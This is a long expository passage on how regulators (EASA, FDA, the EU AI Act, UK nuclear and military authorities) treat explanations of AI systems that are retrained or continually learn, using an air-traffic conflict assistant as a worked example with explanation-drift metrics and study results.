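Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act applies to them directly, alongside the existing device rules. Aviation is in Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. Articles 11 to 14 and Article 86 do not apply to Section B.

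Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's civil aviation regulation to avoid having two systems of approval for the same aircraft part. The Omnibus states that the AI rules should respect the sector's technical needs without interfering with its existing authorities and procedures. When the Commission adopts rules under the aviation regulation for AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 108*). The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, a change that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as a technical correction.

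This duty binds the Commission as a rule-maker, so it places no requirements on the maker of a runway detector until the Commission adopts an aviation rule. It is also weaker than the duty for machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B as well. For machinery, the Commission must ensure that the new rules reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it only has to take those requirements into account, and it has no deadline for adopting the rules.

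Article 108 covers the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so requirements for documentation, instructions, logs and human oversight could all become part of aviation law. It does not cover Article 86, so if an aircraft landed on the grass because its runway detector failed, a passenger would have no right under the Act to an explanation of the failure and would have to wait for the accident report.

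Annex I of the Act refers to the aviation regulation in connection with the design and production of unmanned aircraft, so it is unclear whether a runway detector for airliners or a conflict assistant on the ground counts as high-risk. This makes little practical difference, because Articles 11 to 14 would not apply directly either way, and Article 108 refers to safety components without limiting them to unmanned aircraft.

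### Nuclear power and the international specification

Nuclear regulators have so far concentrated on how to characterise AI systems rather than on when to explain them. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and its American and Canadian counterparts look at how much a system does without human involvement and how serious its failure would be. EASA uses much the same two factors. British nuclear law leaves more to the company running the plant, which has to argue in a safety case that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. A company that wanted to use an opaque model would therefore have to justify the explanations it planned to give control-room staff.

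The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes ways to meet different people's needs for explanations throughout a system's life. It could help an applicant choose a method, but it is voluntary, so a regulator would still have to decide which explanations to require and when.

| Regime | Audience | Moment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA test for exempt software | Clinician | Before acting on the advice | Criteria binding, guidance not |
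| NHS checkpoints | Safety officers and clinicians who evaluate the system | Five stages, from hazard identification to surveillance | None, a researcher's proposal |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Authorities and the bodies that assess products | Before sale | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I, Section A) |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation that uses the system | Before and during use | Same dates |
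| AI Act, Article 14 | Person who oversees the system | During use | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider, deployer and authorities | Recorded during use, read later | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision | After the decision, on request | In force since 2 August 2026, but doubtful in practice before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 108 | European Commission | When it writes aviation rules | Binding on the Commission only |
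| UK nuclear regulation | Regulator, through the plant's safety case | Before use, then at reviews | Safety case binding, AI paper not |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Developers, users and policymakers | Throughout the system's life | Voluntary |

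## How explanations change when a model is retrained

A certifier's acceptance of an explanation of the conflict assistant applies to only one version of the model. That version is unlikely to stay in service for long, because traffic changes. If airlines buy aircraft that climb faster, a model trained on older flights will predict their climbs badly. This mismatch between the training data and the data in use is called dataset shift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model.

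*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three ways to retrain a model. Under conventional updating, engineers retrain it occasionally, when someone notices a problem. Under dynamic updating, they monitor performance constantly but still release separate updates. Under continuous updating, new data routinely flow back into training.

### How continual learning works

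In periodic retraining, engineers collect recent flights, usually add them to the old ones, train a new version, test it and install it. Between updates the model is static. In continual learning, training carries on from the current parameters with new data, often without access to most of the old data. A single step looks like this:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; new examples)

Here L is the cost function and η sets the size of the step. If these steps happen while the system is in use, this is online learning, and the version that gave a warning at nine o'clock may no longer exist at ten. Copies that are updated separately can also diverge. Hatherley points out that if two hospitals each update their copy of the same system with their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses from identical inputs.

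The formula contains only new examples, so nothing in it protects what the model learned from the old ones. If the assistant learned from winter flights and then trains only on summer flights, it may get worse at winter traffic. This is catastrophic forgetting. With T tasks in sequence, and A_ij as the accuracy on task i after training on task j, researchers measure it as

F = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ( max_j A_ij − A_iT )

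where the sum runs over all tasks except the last. If accuracy on winter flights was 95% at its best and is 83% after the summer training, the assistant has forgotten 12 percentage points.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: mixing old examples into the new training (replay), penalising changes to important parameters, and adding capacity for new tasks. All of them have to balance protecting old skills against learning new ones. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that replay preserved performance on earlier tasks while the networks' internal representations drifted further with every new task. A network can therefore keep its skills but change how it carries them out. Holding an old representation in place stopped the drift but made later tasks harder to learn.

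The assistant's own warnings can also distort the data. Suppose it predicts a slow climb and warns the controller, who tells the aircraft to level off. The recorded climb is then slow because of the warning. A model retrained on that record will predict even slower climbs for similar aircraft and trigger more warnings. Engineers can leave out interrupted climbs, but then they lose many of the flights that triggered warnings.

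### Two versions with the same test results

Suppose the assistant scores the risk of a slow climb from two inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1. Input a is the aircraft's weight and b is the length of its planned flight. They usually move together, because long flights need more fuel. After retraining, the coefficients have swapped:

Version 1: f₁ = 0.8a + 0.2b
Version 2: f₂ = 0.2a + 0.8b

| Aircraft | a | b | Version 1 | Version 2 |
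|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, short flight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy, long flight | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heavy, short flight | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Light, long flight | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both versions give 1.0 for the heavy aircraft on a long flight, but weight contributes 0.8 of that in version 1 and 0.2 in version 2.

The scores differ by f₁ − f₂ = 0.6(a − b). If a equals b on every test flight, a million flights will not distinguish the versions. Real inputs are never quite so closely tied, but the difference can still be tiny. If a and b have the same average, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the typical (root mean square) difference is

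0.6 · s · √(2(1 − ρ))

With s = 0.25 and ρ = 0.98, that is 0.03, which would change very few warnings.

Suppose a heavily loaded cargo aircraft takes off on a short flight. If the assistant warns above 0.5, version 1 gives a warning and version 2 does not. A controller who trained with version 1 has learned that heavy aircraft trigger warnings, so they take the lack of one as a good sign. The latent explainability that EASA hopes for has become a false belief, and the certifier's file, which lists weight as the most important factor, is wrong too.

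Hatherley calls the general problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot tell how or why an update changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. He cites earlier experiments in which people's performance with a model dropped sharply after an update, then recovered as they learned how the new version behaved. That temporary drop would be a safety risk if users had to learn the new version while handling real traffic.

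### Measuring the change

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposed several measures for comparing different explanation methods, and the same formulas work for two versions of a model. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common:

|top_k(E₁) ∩ top_k(E₂)| / k

Another approach treats each explanation as a list of contributions φ and adds up the differences:

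d = Σ |φ₁ᵢ − φ₂ᵢ|

For the heavy aircraft on a long flight, the explanations are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so d = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

| Measure | Identical explanations | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 (same input in the same place) | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 (same input, same direction) | 1 | 1 |
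| Sum of differences, d | 0 | 1.2 |
| Cosine similarity (angle between the lists) | 1 | 0.47 |
| Kendall's tau (order of all pairs) | 1 | −1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (natural logarithms) | 0 | 0.44 |

An applicant could truthfully report perfect feature agreement for this update by choosing k = 2. Similar selective reporting is possible with real data. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the cosine similarity of explanations from different years was at least 0.991, but Kendall's tau fell as low as 0.758, because the large contributions had hardly changed while smaller ones had changed rank.

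For a series of K versions, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) averages the distance between each version and the next:

1/(K − 1) · Σ d(A_k, A_{k+1})

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide slow change. If the swap in the example were spread over 60 daily updates, the distance between consecutive versions would be only 0.02. Engineers should also compare every version with the one that the certifier approved.

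### Explanations before and after retraining

Even a fixed model's average explanation changes when the cases change, so a fair test has to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of new cases. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, separated them using synthetic card payments. Wu trained one model on the first three months and then kept it fixed, and retrained another every month on all the data so far. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between SHAP explanations of consecutive months, and the lowest Kendall's tau against the first month.

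| Payments | Fixed: distance | Fixed: lowest tau | Retrained: distance | Retrained: lowest tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.061 | 0.72 |
| Actual fraud | 0.057 | 0.82 | 0.074 | 0.68 |

Retraining tripled the distance for payments as a whole. For the highest-scoring payments, the ones a fraud analyst would see, most of the distance was there even without retraining. An engineer who plots only the overall average would miss this difference. Some of the gap is probably sampling noise, since there were far fewer fraud cases. This was also an exploratory audit of one kind of model on one data set.

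In other systems, the effect of retraining on explanations varies considerably. For three large recommendation models, *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) reports that the rank correlation of the 100 most important inputs was 0.85 to 0.92 across one month of retraining, but 0.67 to 0.81 across two. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) found that in an industrial process the order of the main inputs stayed nearly the same through several updates, although the data had drifted. Retraining does not always change an explanation much, so it makes sense to measure the change before assuming it is large.

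In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with most layers frozen and then with more of them unfrozen. They compared each image's heat maps from the two phases, using the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured overlap as the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights.

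| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The networks' answers on these images stayed correct after retraining, but the highlighted areas changed, in ResNet50V2 by more than half on one measure. Which network looks most stable depends on the explanation method, so an applicant who reported only LayerCAM could overstate InceptionV3's stability. The networks improved overall between the phases, so part of the change in highlighted areas may reflect better learning.

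### Equally accurate models that explain themselves differently

Retraining a model on the same data can change its explanations because training involves chance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) studies pools of 100 networks that differ only in their starting parameters, in the order of the training data, or in dropout, which switches off random units during training. It compares pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy, and only on inputs where both give the same answer.

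On tables of measurements, new starting parameters generally changed which inputs were most important more than the other two sources of chance did. The three sources differed less in their effects on images. The conflict assistant works with tables of measurements, so its developer might keep explanations steadier by reusing the same starting parameters each time the model is retrained.

The answers can also vary. For up to about half the images in one set of photographs, at least two of the near-equal networks gave different labels. That figure includes any disagreement within a large pool, so two particular networks would disagree much less often.

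Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. When inputs are so closely related that equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it declares no ties. A faithful ranking must put weight first for version 1 and flight length first for version 2, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer.

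The effect also appeared in a breast-cancer data set with 30 measurements per sample. Two of these, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained tree models, their order of importance reversed in 48% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The data split changed along with the random seed, which accounts for some of the instability across the data set. Among retrained neural networks, 87% of all pairs of measurements changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Repeating the SHAP calculation on one fixed network with different background cases made only 4% to 11% of pairs change order that often. Most of the instability therefore came from the networks, not the explanation method.

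Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order of features remains uncertain. Even with averages over 25 models, the order of perimeter and area reversed in 30% of comparisons. A larger objection for certification is that the average describes a family of models, while the controller works with only one of them. The average would be faithful only if the developer deployed all the models and combined their outputs.

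Simpler models may avoid part of the problem. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that changing the random seed altered the explanations of neural networks but not those of support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training normally leads to a single best solution.

### Detecting changed data through explanations

If the model stays fixed, a change in its explanations can reveal a change in the data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a small example with two inputs whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. Each input's distribution stays the same, so testing the inputs separately doesn't detect the change. But the distribution of SHAP values changes because the model combines the two inputs.

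This would not work on the two versions above if engineers tested each contribution separately. In a purely additive model, the contribution of a depends only on a, so a change in how a relates to b does not affect it. The novelty score described earlier for altitude and speed would detect the change, since it accounts for correlations. The advantage of explanations is that changes in inputs the model hardly uses barely affect them, so testing explanations might save engineers some false alarms.

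A later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), found that simple tests on the inputs did about as well as tests on explanations in one experiment but failed completely in another. The thesis does not settle whether testing explanations works for images, as it would need to for the runway detector.

### Training that preserves the old explanation

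Developers can also train a model to keep its explanations stable. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, stored a heat map with each replayed image and penalised the network if its later maps differed. This reduced forgetting as well as drift in the explanations.

*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) points out that this approach can preserve a network's mistakes, because the stored map comes from the network itself. If the network was already recognising a bird by the leaves behind it, the penalty trains it to keep relying on the leaves. In the paper's method, a language model lists visible features of each species, such as a curved beak, and a second model finds them in the image. Training then rewards attention to those areas.

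They tested it on 200 bird species learned in ten batches:

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic replay | 64.3% | 14.3 |
| Best replay without explanations | 71.9% | 9.3 |
| Replay with stored heat maps | 72.2% | 9.1 |
| Replay with named features | 79.7% | 5.3 |
| All species learned at once | 83.0% | – |

Stored heat maps barely improved on the best ordinary replay, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the network to focus on named features. For the runway detector, these could be threshold markings and runway edges. But a certifier should then give less weight to a heat map that highlights the markings, because the developer trained the network to produce such maps.

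Decision trees allow a more exact comparison, because a tree's explanation is a set of ranges, such as "weight above 60 tonnes and temperature above 25 °C". Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, builds the new tree to minimise

(average error) + λ · (average change in the ranges)

The second average covers only cases that the old tree got right, since there is little reason to preserve the explanation of a mistake. On ten data sets, a small λ gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary retraining with less change in the explanations. A large λ changed the explanations even less but lost more of the accuracy gained by retraining. Trees designed to learn continually from a stream of data preserved their explanations less well on most of the data sets, so small, frequent updates do not guarantee stable explanations. Suzuki has not tested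 whether users benefit from more stable explanations.

### What a change in explanation proves

Suppose the assistant's explanations ranked weight first before retraining and now rank flight length first. The easiest cause to rule out is noise in the explanation method. Engineers can explain the old version twice with different random samples. If the order changes there too, the new ranking is weak evidence that the model itself changed. They can also try a second explanation method, but agreement between the two is not proof, since both may share a weakness.

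If the change remains, the model has probably begun to use its inputs differently. To find out whether that matters, engineers can run both versions on cases where weight and flight length don't follow their usual relationship. If such cases are rare in the recordings, engineers can construct them, as long as the combinations are physically possible. In the example, the two versions differ by 0.6 for a heavy aircraft on a short flight, a difference that might not show up in a million ordinary flights.

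A switch between correlated inputs, often called harmless, preserves accuracy as long as the inputs move together, but even then it changes how the system fails. If an airline stops sending aircraft weights, version 1 loses most of its information, while version 2 loses very little. If the operational design domain includes heavy aircraft on short flights, the switch is not harmless, and controllers need to know about it before the update goes live.

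A model can also change without changing its explanation for a particular flight. Suppose a third version is f₃ = 0.8a² + 0.2b. For the heavy aircraft on a long flight, the contributions are still 0.8 and 0.2, as in version 1. For an aircraft of medium weight, with a = 0.5, weight contributes 0.2 instead of 0.4. Engineers who compared the two versions only on the heaviest aircraft would miss this change.

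## How regulators treat models that are updated or keep learning

An authority can limit the problem of outdated explanations by allowing a model to change only between approved versions, as EASA has chosen to do. It told Halldale that under NPA 2025-07, its draft specifications for trustworthy AI, certified systems may not learn continuously or online while in operation. Developers must train the model offline, introduce each update through a controlled and documented change process, and monitor the model in service. EASA says the ban applies "at this stage", so the agency may relax it later.

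Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning. In its announcement of the paper, EASA presents this as one more technique and does not mention learning during operation. Reinforcement learning does not have to continue in service, because a program can do all its practising in a simulator and the developer can then fix its parameters before approval. A program that kept practising with real aircraft would sometimes have to try actions it did not already rate as best in order to find better ones, and no controller would want that in a busy sector.

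### What an applicant has to explain again

A developer who changes an approved model can reuse some of the old evidence. In Issue 02, EASA distinguishes four kinds of change and lists the objectives that apply again after each. The table shows the objectives that concern explanation.

| Objective | New airport or control centre | New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | New version of the training software | New computer to run the model |
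|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01: who needs an explanation | Reuse | Again | Reuse | Reuse |
| EXP-02: why they need it | Reuse | Again | Reuse | Reuse |
| EXP-03: methods of explanation | Again | Again | Again | Reuse |
| EXP-04 to EXP-09: monitoring and recording | Again | Again | Again | Again |

The pattern is sensible because moving the conflict assistant to another control centre does not change who needs explanations, but it may change what the model relies on. New training software can produce a slightly different model, which is presumably why EXP-03 applies again when that software changes.

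The table has no column for retraining the same model for the same job on newer data, which is probably the change developers will want most often. The closest column is the one for a new control centre, where EASA expects new data and new evidence that the model generalises. EASA also has guidance on transfer learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new or related task. The applicant can take credit for the original model's explanations but has to add to them to cover the retrained model. The same rule would work well for ordinary retraining.

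The table also omits the objectives on explanations for operators (EXP-10 onwards), possibly only because it covers learning assurance and EASA deals with operators in a separate chapter. But an applicant who used the table as a checklist could update the certifier's explanation without updating the controller's.

### Learned and learning systems

In its roadmap, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a model with fixed parameters "learned" AI and one that adapts in service "learning" AI. Developers can assure learned AI during design and validation, according to the agency's statement quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and weaken its original safety case, according to the agency's text in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

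The distinction is useful but slightly too simple, because the evidence for a learned model can also become outdated as traffic changes. EASA seems more alert to this problem and advised Asia-Pacific authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment. Applicants may find it hard to give a good answer, since *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) found that practical guidance for the operating phase was still vague or left to developers and operators.

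British military advice, like EASA's, favours fixed models, but it does not ban adaptive ones. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed within a defined operational design domain. It also suggests using safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, to bound the behaviour of the whole system. It says adaptive systems with safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. For uncrewed aircraft that need no certification, it says safety nets, manual overrides, kill switches or limits on operation might make up for the missing assurance.

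### Change plans for medical devices

American medical regulation is more permissive. A December 2022 change in the law gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

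The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance. This software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It rates the quality of the live image and displays instructions for moving the probe. In a study by Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and in 98.8% of cases experts judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle.

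The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state the level of change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and give the metrics, acceptance criteria and test methods for changes within its scope. Suppose the protocol covered improvements to the guidance for patients with obesity. To make one, the manufacturer would collect new images as the protocol prescribes, retrain the model and test it against the criteria. If the new version passed, the manufacturer could release it, revise the labelling and inform users; otherwise the old version would stay in use. Adding guidance for scanning a different organ would change the device's purpose and so need a new submission.

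Manufacturers document updates made within a plan in their own quality systems, so little about them is public. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an update changed what the model relies on, and the FDA's guidance does not require manufacturers to compare explanations from the old and new versions.

Covering explanations in a change plan matters less for Caption Guidance than it might for other models, because a nurse who follows one of its instructions sees at once whether the ultrasound image improves. Someone who responds to a sepsis alarm can't check it as quickly, so a change plan for a sepsis model should cover explanations too.

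Fixed acceptance criteria also offer less protection if the manufacturer can keep trying. Suppose a version that is really too weak has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If engineers train 20 such versions and test each independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require new test data after a failure.

The FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to propose changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another. A continually learning device is therefore possible in principle, and so is the problem Hatherley raised, in which a doctor gets different answers at two hospitals.

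### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act also permits changes that the provider planned in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these planned changes, so a deployer such as a hospital should know what kinds of change to expect, although the provider does not have to announce each one as it happens.

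Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. The conflict assistant's effect on recorded climb rates, described earlier, is an example of such a feedback loop.

Article 108 covers the duty to control feedback loops but not Article 43's exemption for planned changes, so only the duty is set to apply in aviation. The Act allows for high-risk systems that learn in use, and EASA's ban on such learning is stricter than anything in Article 15.

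### Four ways to update the conflict assistant

Suppose the assistant has started giving false warnings about a new, faster-climbing aircraft type. The assistant's developer could choose among four designs or combine some of them.

EASA now expects **a frozen model with re-approval**. When engineers notice false warnings, they collect data from recent flights, train a new version offline and verify it. The air traffic service provider assesses the safety of the change and notifies its authority, which decides whether to review it. The certifier can then see a new development explanation before the release. Under European licensing rules, controllers get conversion training if the safety assessment finds they need it.

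That condition is a weak point, because the two versions compared earlier, which swapped the importance of weight and flight length, differed so little in ordinary traffic that an assessor might see no need for training. Aircraft systems have a similar weakness. A manufacturer with the right approval can itself approve changes that it classifies as minor, and retraining a model can look like a minor change in every test the manufacturer thought to run.

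With **a pre-approved range of changes**, the certifier would do most of its work at the beginning. For example, the plan might allow new parameters but no new inputs, and require the assistant to find at least 97% of conflicts in every season. It could also require testing each update on a fixed set of unusual flights, such as heavy aircraft on short routes. If the main reason for a warning changed on more than 5% of these flights, controllers would need a briefing before the release. If it changed on more than 20%, the update would go back to the certifier. These thresholds are invented, and nobody has established the right ones.

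Aviation already accepts regular updates to navigation databases on similar terms. Suppliers update these databases, which list runways and routes, every 28 days. The computer that uses them does not need a new approval each time, because the authority relies on the supplier's process. However, a neural network's parameters cannot be checked against an official publication the way runway data can.

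**A shadow version** receives the same live data as the approved one, but its warnings go only to a log. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA makes room in Proposed Issue 03 for such "shadow operations" as a way to gather service experience. They are efficient because reviewers need to study only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose that happens 400 times in a month, and that the new version is right in 230 of those cases and the old one in 170. Then

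z = (230 − 170) / √(230 + 170) = 3

Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance, so the new version is probably better. Engineers can also compare explanations on real traffic, and the provider can turn the most instructive disagreements into training examples.

A shadow trial cannot test everything, however. If the old version warns, the new one does not, and the controller turns an aircraft, nobody learns whether the new version was right not to warn. A trial in July does not show how the new version performs in winter. Shadow trials also cannot show how controllers would react to the new warnings, because controllers never see them.

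**A learning component inside fixed limits** is the only one of the four designs whose model would change while controllers use it. A conventional monitor, which does not learn, checks each output and overrides any that breaks a rule. The certifier approves the monitor and the rule, and relies on them whatever the model learns.

Finding the right rule is difficult. Suppose the learned climb rate may differ from the approved model's prediction by at most 10%. An aircraft passing 30,000 feet will cross the path of another at 34,000 feet in three minutes. The approved model predicts a climb of 1,600 feet a minute, which would put the aircraft 800 feet above the other, close enough to count as a conflict. At 1,760 feet a minute, the highest rate within the limit, it would pass 1,280 feet above, and the warning would disappear. Even a limit that seems tight can therefore let the learning component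 cancel a correct warning.

A safer rule would let the component add warnings but never remove one that the approved model gives. The evidence about missed conflicts would then remain valid. But stricter rules also limit what the system can gain from learning. Under this one, the component could not cancel the false warnings about the new aircraft type, which were the reason for the update.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a very strict approach, using neural networks that do not learn in service. The researchers used the networks to compress the large tables of advice in two experimental collision-avoidance systems. After training, they compared each network's advice with the original table at every grid point and stored any errors in a small correction table. In operation, the program checks the correction table first and uses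 the network only when there is no entry. With suitable designs, the network matched at least 97% of the original entries, and the combined system gave the right advice for all of them. The horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude.

If engineers retrained such a network, they could repeat the comparison, rebuild the correction table and get exactly the same advice at every grid point. An explanation of why the original table recommends a left turn would still be true. Christensen and colleagues guarantee this only at the grid points, but aircraft also fly between them. The method also requires a complete table of right answers. The conflict assistant has no such table, and wouldn't need to keep learning if it had one.

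| Design | When the certifier gets a new explanation | When the controller gets one | Who arranges the controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, re-approved | Before a release, if the authority reviews it | Before a release, if the safety assessment finds a need | The air traffic service provider |
| Pre-approved range | With the plan, then only if an update exceeds it | Before a release, if the plan requires it | The provider, from the developer's account of the change |
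| Shadow version | At the end of the trial | Before the switch, with real examples | The provider, from logged disagreements |
| Bounded learning component | Once for the monitor, then at audits | In training for the limits, and only live for the current model | The provider, but only for the limits |

The aircraft manufacturer would normally define the minimum training for a new cockpit function, and the airline would deliver it. In a hospital, the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

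### What freezing costs

If a model is frozen, the evidence and explanations used to certify it still describe the model in use, controllers can learn how it tends to behave, and investigators know which version to rerun. However, the model can become outdated as operating conditions change.

Most published measurements of how models degrade over time come from outside aviation. *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of model on 32 data sets from health care, transport, finance and weather, and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of cases. *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) followed, over nine years, models that predicted hospital patients' risk of kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before,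 but increasingly overestimated the risk.

That second kind of decay is less serious for explanations. Engineers can often correct it by rescaling the scores, which leaves their order unchanged, so the main reason for a warning would not change from weight to flight length. Controllers would still need to know that the earlier confidence of 90% had been too high.

The cost also depends on how long an update takes. Suppose each version enters service D months after its training data end and stays for T months. The average age of the data behind the model is then

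D + T/2

| Delay before service (D) | Time in service (T) | Average age of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 9 months | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months |

If errors rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, the yearly version with a nine-month delay would average 1.5 points more errors than a fully up-to-date model. Cutting the delay to one month would reduce this to 0.7 points, and also updating monthly would reduce it to 0.15. Continual learning could then remove at most the remaining 0.15 points. In this example, a faster approval process would provide most of the benefit of continual learning while controllers still worked with a fixed model.

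Delays vary widely. The FDA's goal for an ordinary device clearance is 90 days of review, not counting the time the manufacturer spends answering questions. Aviation engineers revised collision-avoidance logic after the 2002 Überlingen accident, but the standard for the new version came out in 2008, and EU Regulation 1332/2011 gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it. The revision also changed a spoken instruction from "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "Level off, level off", so crews needed training. The case shows that a "controlled and documented" change can take years, although this one was unusually slow because the same logic had to work across thousands of aircraft.

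Sudden changes are a better argument for learning in service, because a closed airspace can redirect traffic overnight and a model frozen last month was not trained on the new pattern. But a learning model also needs examples before it can adapt, and the first ones will be the least representative. Until the developer has a tested update, it is safer for a monitor to switch off the assistant for the affected traffic.

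An aviation accident also supports the case for restraint. NASA's X-15 rocket plane had a control system that adjusted its own sensitivity in flight. It worked well on many flights, but in November 1967 one aircraft went into a spin. After the pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, the system drove the controls into a violent oscillation and failed to reduce its sensitivity. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) argues that a modern adaptive controller, designed with a proof of stability, could have prevented the loss. This argument supports adaptive systems whose behaviour engineers can bound mathematically, which is much harder to do for a large neural network.

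### Would continual learning make live explanations necessary?

If a model changes every day, what controllers learned about it in training goes out of date, and so does the certifier's file. There is therefore a strong argument for requiring explanations computed from the model's current parameters, since only those can describe the model that gave a particular warning.

But such an explanation would not be enough to make the model safe. Suppose the assistant has wrongly learned from a feedback loop that a certain type of aircraft climbs slowly. It might then display "Slow climb: aircraft type", which would accurately report the basis for its warning but be wrong about the aircraft. The controller might catch the error, but in the experiments described earlier, even explanations that people could check did little to help them reject bad advice. If the assistant fails to give a needed warning,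 the controller has no explanation to check.

Limits and monitoring can therefore replace live explanations in some systems. If a fixed monitor guarantees that two aircraft will never pass too close to each other, the controller may not need to know why the learning component selected one safe route over another. This works for quantities such as distance, speed and altitude, but not for the runway detector's images. A second position source could bound the detector's error, but the crew would then be relying more on that source than on the detector.

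Controllers would also need to be told what has changed, which they can't learn from a monitor or from an explanation of a single warning. A notice such as "The assistant now predicts a faster climb for this aircraft type, so it will warn later" takes a few seconds to read before a shift and applies to hundreds of decisions. A model that changed hourly would produce too many of these notices, so a sensible provider would release the changes in batches, which would mean returning to periodic updates.

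Investigators would face a similar burden, because to rerun a decision they need the exact parameters the model was using at the time. A model with a million parameters takes up about four megabytes, so saving it once a second would produce roughly 346 gigabytes a day. The recorder could instead store the starting version and every training example in order, but investigators would then have to reproduce the entire training process exactly, including how each calculation was rounded.

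For the conflict assistant, EASA's ban therefore has few drawbacks as long as approvals are quick. The argument would be different for a system that has to adapt within seconds, such as a flight controller on a damaged aircraft. The pilot could not read an explanation in that time, so regulators would have to base approval on the limits.
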